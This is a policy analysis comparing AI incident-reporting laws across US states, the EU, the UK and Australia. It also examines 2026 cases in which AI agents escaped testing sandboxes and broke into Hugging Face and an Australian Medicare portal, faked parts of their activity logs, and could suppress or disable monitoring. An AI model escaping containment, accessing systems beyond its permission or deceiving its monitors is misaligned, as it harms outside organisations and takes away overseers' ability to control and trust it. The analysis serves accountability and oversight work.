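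- The maximum civil penalty for reporting failures and misleading statements is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.
- The office can write regulations, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

The office's rulemaking power could matter most. The office might use it to require follow-up reports after an incident, which are optional under the act. It might also try to require developers to report findings of dangerous capabilities, although a developer could object that the legislature chose to require reports only of incidents.

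Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. He said Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has occurred. They must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, so if one office overlooks a report, the other can still act on it.

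The penalties and internal-use summaries match New York's, but Illinois developers file their ownership statements every year. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028. The incident rules and the ban on misleading statements have no such delay, so they appear to apply when the act takes effect in January 2027.

### The European Union

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

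A serious incident under the Act includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the American definition of a catastrophe, so a developer could have to report an incident that no state law covers.

The Act does not set a number of days for these reports. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies them:

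| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A schedule like this would have made Cruise's gradual disclosure of the dragging much harder to sustain.

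Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that has not signed must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in other ways. Regulators may find it harder to show that such a company missed a deadline, because "undue delay" is open to argument.

The code goes furthest beyond American law in its requirements for model reports. A signatory must normally send the AI Office a report on a systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company describes the evaluations and their results, explains how it judged the risks, and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must include dangerous-capability findings and its internal risk judgment even if the model has never hurt anyone. It must also update the report when it has reason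 to believe that its justification no longer holds.

The reports have two main limits. Like the Commission's own evaluations, they probably do not cover a research model that a company uses only internally. The company also decides which tests are relevant, and an official reading the report cannot see any tests it left out.

The Commission can close part of that gap by requesting documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

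The standard of fault is also lower than in American criminal law, because the Commission need only find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A European provider that answers a formal request cannot rely on Safavian's defense, because the Act itself makes an incomplete answer a violation.

### Federal law and preemption

For a time the United States had a federal rule that covered test results as well as accidents. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly.

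President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized its proposed rule. Under the rule, a developer that found its model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have had to report the result to the federal government before any harm occurred, which no US law in force today requires.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not restore a federal reporting requirement. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary "statement of principles". None of the announced commitments requires a company to report an incident or a test result to a federal agency, or penalizes it for not doing so.

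Congress had not passed a general reporting law for frontier developers by mid-November 2026. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general, including California's, had urged it to act that year. Section 1001 still applies to what companies choose to tell federal officials.

The federal government has put more effort into limiting the state laws. An attempt in Congress to block state AI regulation for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

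An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the FCC, which regulates communications, probably lacks the authority to set reporting rules for AI models. Developers therefore still have to comply with SB 53. Congress could override it, as the House's FRONTIER Act would. The effect on reporting would depend on what replaced the state rules. A federal law with a 72-hour deadline and a broader definition of an incident would give governments more information than they have now. If Congress overrode the state rules without creating an equivalent duty, American officials would have to rely on what developers chose to report.

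The state laws already let developers meet incident requirements by following a sufficiently strict federal rule. In California, the state must first designate the federal standard as at least as strict as its own, and breaking that standard then counts as breaking SB 53. New York has a similar provision but requires a copy of every federal report. Illinois also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits. These provisions would spare companies from filing the same report several times without leaving the states dependent on federal enforcement, but no general federal incident rule exists for the states to designate.

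### Britain and Australia

Britain relies on developers' cooperation. Its government-run AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements, and it has no power to demand access or penalize incomplete answers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised Britain and South Korea that they would publish safety frameworks and define the risks they would treat as intolerable. That July, the British government said it would legislate for the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. Existing duties still apply to some events. For example, a company must usually report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours.

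Australia also has no reporting law specific to frontier AI. In December 2025 its government set aside earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards and chose to rely on existing laws. It now plans legislation, but developers have no deadline to meet until Parliament passes it. Australian privacy law requires notice of serious breaches of personal information, but that requirement would not necessarily cover an AI agent that gained access to unpublished statistics.

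### The rules compared

The New York and Illinois entries describe the law from January 1, 2027.

| Regime | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Dangerous-capability finding, no harm | Internal risk judgment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | Not as an incident; public summary at release | Summary of any assessment of internal use, every 3 months | $1 million per violation |
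| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California | As in California | As in New York |
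| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Yes, in the model report | Yes, in the model report | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| US federal law | None | None | CAISI, if the developer volunteers | No | No | None for silence; criminal penalties for lies |
| United Kingdom | None specific to AI | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | No | No | None |
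| Australia | None specific to AI | None | None | No | No | None |

The most important differences are in the two middle columns, on findings and judgments. Officials would learn of a catastrophe under every regime that requires reports, but only the European regime clearly calls for a company to explain to them why it thought a dangerous model was safe enough to sell.

### The Midas Project's complaints

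SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the company to follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules several times in 2026. OpenAI denies this, and no court has ruled on the accusations.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its internal risk levels. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

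OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company accepted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

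OpenAI's reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document in which it relied on the clarification. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework but requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI could say that it only explained the existing wording, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

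This case would be difficult for the state to win. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was right, and OpenAI could argue that its own was at least reasonable. The good-faith exception would also help OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, but not against a charge of failing to follow the framework. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

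The second set of accusations is easier to check. In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a new document for legal purposes. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed in the framework to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no such tiers.

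OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

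That answer doesn't fully address the complaint. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems not to have followed its framework. If it assigned them privately, its transparency reports seem to have left out results that SB 53 requires it to summarize. OpenAI's best argument is probably that its existing assessments served the same purpose and that the framework allows this. That argument could work for cybersecurity and weapons but is much harder to make for loss of control. Even if a court treated all three releases as violations, the penalty could not exceed $3 million unless the court found several violations in each.

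The dispute also shows a weakness in a law built on companies' own promises. OpenAI could be challenged because it had published a framework with specific categories and tiers. A developer that promised only to "consider relevant risks" would have been almost impossible to catch in a violation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted in February "how low the floor SB 53 sets". New York's requirement of detail should help, but developers still choose the details. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes this flexibility as part of a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and governments check their claims. It also concludes that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

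In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These claims do not depend on the attack being a reportable incident.

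Two days after the suit, Governor Newsom released recommendations for new legislation. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model, and have the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. State standards would stop a developer from reducing its legal risk by making weaker safety promises.

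## How AI companies told governments about the 2026 security breaches

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into outsiders' computer systems. California officials concluded that state law did not require the best-known case to be reported, so developers largely decided whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face five days after the victim announced it. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had entered one of the government's Medicare systems.

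### Hugging Face and California's reporting rule

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

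It is less clear what governments heard, and when. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not specify in that statement which authorities or whether they knew before the public did. OpenAI may have had something to report as early as May, when it says it detected irregular activity, according to Mission Local. Detecting irregular activity is different from knowing that agents are out of control, but the May warning would matter a great deal under the "knew or should have known" standard that NHTSA applied to carmakers.

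At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office receives the reports, so its interpretation matters, but the attorney general enforces the law and a court could disagree.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and there is no sign that the attack caused any of these. It is less clear whether the attack fits the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, after Snow had testified, the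 outside researchers from METR and Redwood reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have to show that this deception revealed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and one attack on a company that hosts AI models might not be enough.

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow reading, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

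A reporting duty would probably have changed little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI announced the incident publicly well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows, and later technical accounts contained far more than the "short and plain statement" the act requires. A duty would have mattered more for incidents that nobody announced. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

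On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information.

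This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. But it would leave out agents that compromise only their developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did, even though such an incident may be the first warning that they could attack someone else's. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI still welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to many policymakers. The legislature was in the last days of its session. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in this way if the law stayed the same.

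In October, OpenAI went further in a letter to Governor Newsom, supporting mandatory shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An audit could find incidents that fall below any reporting threshold if the auditor is allowed to see the logs.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

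Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests or to publish what it already knew. The public learned of the breaches about three months after the earliest of these tests.

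Meta also disclosed that its AI systems had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization. The Next Web reported that this disclosure came within days of OpenAI's announcement. KQED had earlier listed Meta and Google DeepMind among the developers that had revealed no such failures, but cautioned that failures could still have happened, since no law in force required the companies to tell the public. The same caution applies to Google's record since then.

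These disclosures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Each company chose how far back to search and what to count as an incident, so one that searched thoroughly and published everything could appear to have the worst record. It is easier to compare how the incidents became public. Anthropic announced its breaches itself, whereas outsiders first revealed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the hijacked German website and the Medicare breach.

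On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. By then OpenAI had already emailed an Australian agency about the Medicare breach, but the news had not yet reached the prime minister's office.

### Australia's Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs. On November 23, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on these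 documents, and the table below is drawn from that article. Dates are in Australian time, so the table gives the date of the breach as June 19, while some accounts give June 18.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public | 83 |
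| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 14 | Staff begin checking the claim, and the agency's security chief alerts other technology executives | 87 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

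The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident were a failure of monitoring rather than candor, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The next 29 days, between discovery and notification, are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The rules below show how long other companies get to report a problem once they know of it. None of them applied to this notification. The dates assume that the reporting period began on August 12, which favors OpenAI because its staff may have known earlier.

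| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report | OpenAI's email came |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | August 15 | 26 days later |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | August 17 | 24 days later |
| American vehicle makers | 5 working days | August 19 | 22 days later |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 27 | 14 days later |

OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short warning in August and the details later, as a carmaker does when it files a first defect report. The delay mattered because the agency did not know it had a weakness to fix, and in the meantime anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

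The email was fairly informative. OpenAI's security team disclosed that a model had found a way into the server and read internal files, and said its review had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. However, the team called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox meant for members of the public who spot weaknesses. An official sorting that inbox could easily have mistaken a report of an intrusion by the sender's own software for a routine tip about a flaw. As with Cruise's crash video, the agency had the facts, but the company had not made sure that the right officials would notice them.

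Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of notification "unacceptable". He said he had told Sam Altman this directly.

The government was slow too. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before staff began checking its claims. The prime minister's office and the national bodies that handle cybersecurity and AI safety didn't get the news until nine days after the email reached the agency. A few of those days were reasonable, because an agency should confirm such a claim before alarming ministers, and its staff had begun repairs while still investigating. But they could have forwarded the email to the national cybersecurity office before finishing those checks. The messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

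Albanese made the breach public in late September. His deputy, Richard Marles, called it "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor". The government had also checked the agent's contact with three other official websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and had reached only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the later timeline shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before turning to the Medicare portal. Marles may have been right that the agent obtained only public information, but trying to reach restricted data is not normal use of a public website.

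The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related security incidents and to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. It also ordered a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The Straits Times described OpenAI as contrite at the parliamentary hearing on October 6. Jason Kwon admitted there that the breach might have stayed hidden if the company had not reported it. His admission counts both for and against OpenAI, because the company volunteered the information without a clear legal duty to do so, but the government had no other way of finding out. Ministers now plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

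### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state makes the allegations in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but has not yet proved them.

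The alleged deception mainly concerns what OpenAI told customers and the public. The state says the company assured them that it tested experimental models under strict control, constant oversight and robust monitoring, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that the company allegedly lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

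The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not separately confirmed attacks. A loss of control might be as serious as the Hugging Face attack or as limited as an agent briefly reaching a network it should not have used. Without a description of each case, neither the state nor the public can tell how many were serious.

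OpenAI allegedly refused to provide descriptions of the incidents. The state accuses it of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some incidents only in general terms. Bonta sued 47 days after the subpoena was served, which Headwaters Wire dates to September 30. That is a short time for a dispute over documents, and some redactions may have been justified, since a detailed account of a breach can expose weaknesses at the victim. Neither point would explain a refusal to list the incidents. If the allegation is true, OpenAI gave the state a total but withheld the information needed to interpret it. Openly withholding information is not deceit, however, and the usual remedy is a court order to comply.

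Bonta's choice of laws reflects the limits of SB 53. The emergency office had already said that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, and the act's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with a developer's framework, not a company's security in general. California's Unfair Competition Law is much broader, prohibiting "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices in any industry. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state generally has to show that statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone at the company knew they were false. The state therefore avoids the problem prosecutors faced with Boeing and General Motors of showing what a particular employee knew.

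The nuisance claim doesn't depend on deception. A public nuisance harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim is weaker because nuisance law developed around hazards such as polluted water and blocked roads, and a court may doubt that it extends to a company's software tests.

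The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests models, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements or the people who saw them. The order could matter more to OpenAI than the money because it could govern how the company develops its models.

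Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Other developers' disclosures give some support to his claim that the problem was shared, but they do not show that those companies made the same public assurances or failed to answer a subpoena.

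| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Both companies' accounts and the outside review | Established |
| An agent retrieved non-public Medicare data | OpenAI's email and the Australian government | Established |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's account of what OpenAI told it | Self-reported; severity unknown |
| OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs | Complaint | Alleged; OpenAI has acknowledged irregular activity in May |
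| OpenAI's assurances about testing were misleading | Complaint | Alleged |
| OpenAI refused to answer the subpoenas properly | Complaint | Alleged; OpenAI says it engaged constructively |

Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less as a result. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, much as prosecutors do when a company comes forward.

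On November 22 Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

### Congress and other states

Members of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee wrote to Altman in September asking about the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Mission Local reported that month that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". The company could decline to answer a senator's letter without penalty unless the committee issued a subpoena. But if OpenAI did answer, a deliberate lie about something material could be a crime, because § 1001 covers authorized investigations by congressional committees and subcommittees.

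A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says the company "released" an experimental model in July, but the attack came from an internal test, and at least one of the models involved was not yet available to the public. If the states asked only about released products, their request would miss most of the testing in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

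## Deciding what to tell a government about a dangerous AI capability

Hugging Face and Services Australia could have noticed the intrusions into their own systems, but nobody outside a developer can see the result of an internal test. When a test suggests that a model could help someone cause serious harm, the evidence may be mixed and no one has been harmed yet. In the United States, the company decides almost alone whether to tell officials before release.

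### An invented case

The following case is invented. A large frontier developer in California plans to release a new model on March 15, 2027. On January 11 its policy staff told CAISI that the model posed "no new risk", and they believed it. Three documents then circulated inside the company:

- On February 1 a safety team reported that the model had completed a hazardous task, one step in making a biological weapon, in 3 of 10 trials.
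- On February 8 a second team, using a different setup, reported 0 of 10.
- On February 12 an analyst's memo put the chance of serious misuse within a year of release at 5 percent.

CAISI has seen none of them.

The two test results conflict less than they seem to. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about a one in nine chance of failing ten times in a row, so chance could explain the difference. The first team may also have been better at getting the model to perform. The higher figure matters more for safety, because a malicious user can keep trying. At a 30 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time.

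### The five duties applied

Current law does not punish the January statement, because the staff believed it. Repeating it in February would be riskier. An employee who no longer believed it after reading the results could violate § 1001 by repeating it. Even if nobody had shown that employee the results, the company could breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because sincerity alone is no excuse.

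But the ban covers only catastrophic risk. The definition of that term in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer could therefore argue that its model had only repeated what textbooks contain.

Boeing's pilots briefed the FAA for months without knowing that MCAS had changed, which suggests that only people who have read the test results should brief officials. A candid report would give those results instead of the phrase "no new risk" and identify the baseline for comparison. If the company's previous model also succeeds in 3 of 10 trials under the first team's setup, the phrase is accurate, but the older model is more dangerous than anyone had thought.

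Sending CAISI only the second team's result would be a half-truth, so the duty not to mislead by omission would determine whether the developer could do it. SB 53's ban would probably cover the omission if the risk is catastrophic, but § 1001 would be harder to apply because the figure is accurate. Cruise's omission was easy to prove because NHTSA's form required post-crash details, but American law has no such form for AI test results.

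*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. If two teams tested a model and disagreed about what the results meant, the report would include both teams' results and the dispute. The checklist assesses only the reporting, so a weak test that a developer describes fully would still pass.

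No American law requires the developer to report the finding to a government on its own initiative before release. Three successes in a laboratory are not a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, giving CAISI the model to evaluate is not deployment, so it does not trigger the public transparency report. The quarterly summaries sent to California cover risks from internal use, but the memo concerns misuse by the public. The first disclosure the law requires is therefore the public summary due on March 15. The European model report is due the same day if the developer has signed the code and releases the model in Europe.

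Companies' own promises add little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to "aim to share relevant information" with authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, and scores it 50 percent because it is vague. Competitors might even hear about a dangerous capability before the government does. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about "capabilities of concern", though it is unclear how they use the arrangement.

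The vehicle rule would require a first report within five working days. If that period began with the first team's result, the report would be due on February 8, the day the second team finished. The 60 days that nuclear suppliers get to evaluate a suspect part would end on April 2, more than two weeks after release, so a comparable AI rule would need a deadline tied to the release date as well as to the discovery. GM's delay is a reason to start counting from the test result rather than from a committee's decision. A candid company would send a short notice on February 8 saying that the two teams disagreed and that it was still testing.

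Leaving the January statement uncorrected is probably not an offense by itself, since no American rule makes the developer update CAISI. Makers of cars and large airliners must update what they have told their regulators. Staff would commit an offense if they agreed to keep CAISI misinformed by deceit. A candid correction would quote the January statement and withdraw it, without conceding that anyone had lied. It should go to the officials who heard the original statement, because Boeing's disclosure to a different FAA office did not help the one that set pilot training.

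The last duty is to keep records and answer questions. SB 53's five-year retention rule does not cover the raw transcripts of the 20 trials, but destroying them to obstruct a federal evaluation could violate § 1519. If CAISI asks whether any team has got the model to complete the task, the developer may decline to answer but may not falsely say no. The operator of the Davis-Besse reactor paid large penalties for describing its inspections as more complete than they were. A careful developer would keep the transcripts, the model version, both setups, the memo and any replies, and would tell CAISI about any tests it had cut short or never run.

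### Two drafts

A misleading letter to CAISI could read as follows:

> We have finished testing the model ahead of its release on March 15. In our latest evaluation it failed the hazardous task in all ten trials. We still believe, as we told you in January, that it poses no new risk.

An adequate one would be longer:

> On January 11 we told you that this model posed no new risk. We withdraw that statement. In February one team saw the model complete the task described in the confidential annex in 3 of 10 trials. A second team, using a different setup, saw it succeed in none of 10. Both tested the release version with its safeguards off. We do not know whether the setups or chance explain the difference, and we will send you the results of 100 more trials by March 5. We have not yet run our previous model in the first team's setup. One analyst puts the chance of serious misuse within a year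 of release at 5 percent. Two senior colleagues think that estimate is too high, and we attach their reasons. Your staff may read every transcript at our office.

The first two sentences of the misleading letter are literally true. But the word "latest" hides the February 1 result, and "as we told you" relies on an understanding the company knows is out of date, as Forkner's emails to the FAA did. The adequate letter doesn't explain how to perform the task. It also doesn't promise to delay the release, because a duty of candor concerns what officials know, not what the company then decides.

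### When an opinion misleads

The sentence beginning "We continue to believe" is harder to judge because it states an opinion. The main American authority on such statements is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. After the government sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks, pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

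The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact. It can also mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor may infer something about how the speaker formed the opinion. A company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, may mislead investors even if it believes what it says. But it need not disclose every contrary view. The Court gave the example of a single junior attorney's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

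By analogy, the memo's importance depends on its standing within the company. If it sets out the safety team's considered view, the letter's opinion that there is "no new risk" conflicts with what the company knows. If it is one analyst's guess and the rest of the team has rejected it for good reasons, leaving it out might not make the letter misleading. The 3 successes in 10 trials are a fact, and they undercut the letter's opinion whatever the memo's standing.

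The Court also noted that a more specific opinion suggests a more detailed investigation. A developer that reports "5 percent" should therefore say whether the figure came from a model, a poll of experts or one person's intuition. Otherwise, officials may give the number more weight than it deserves.

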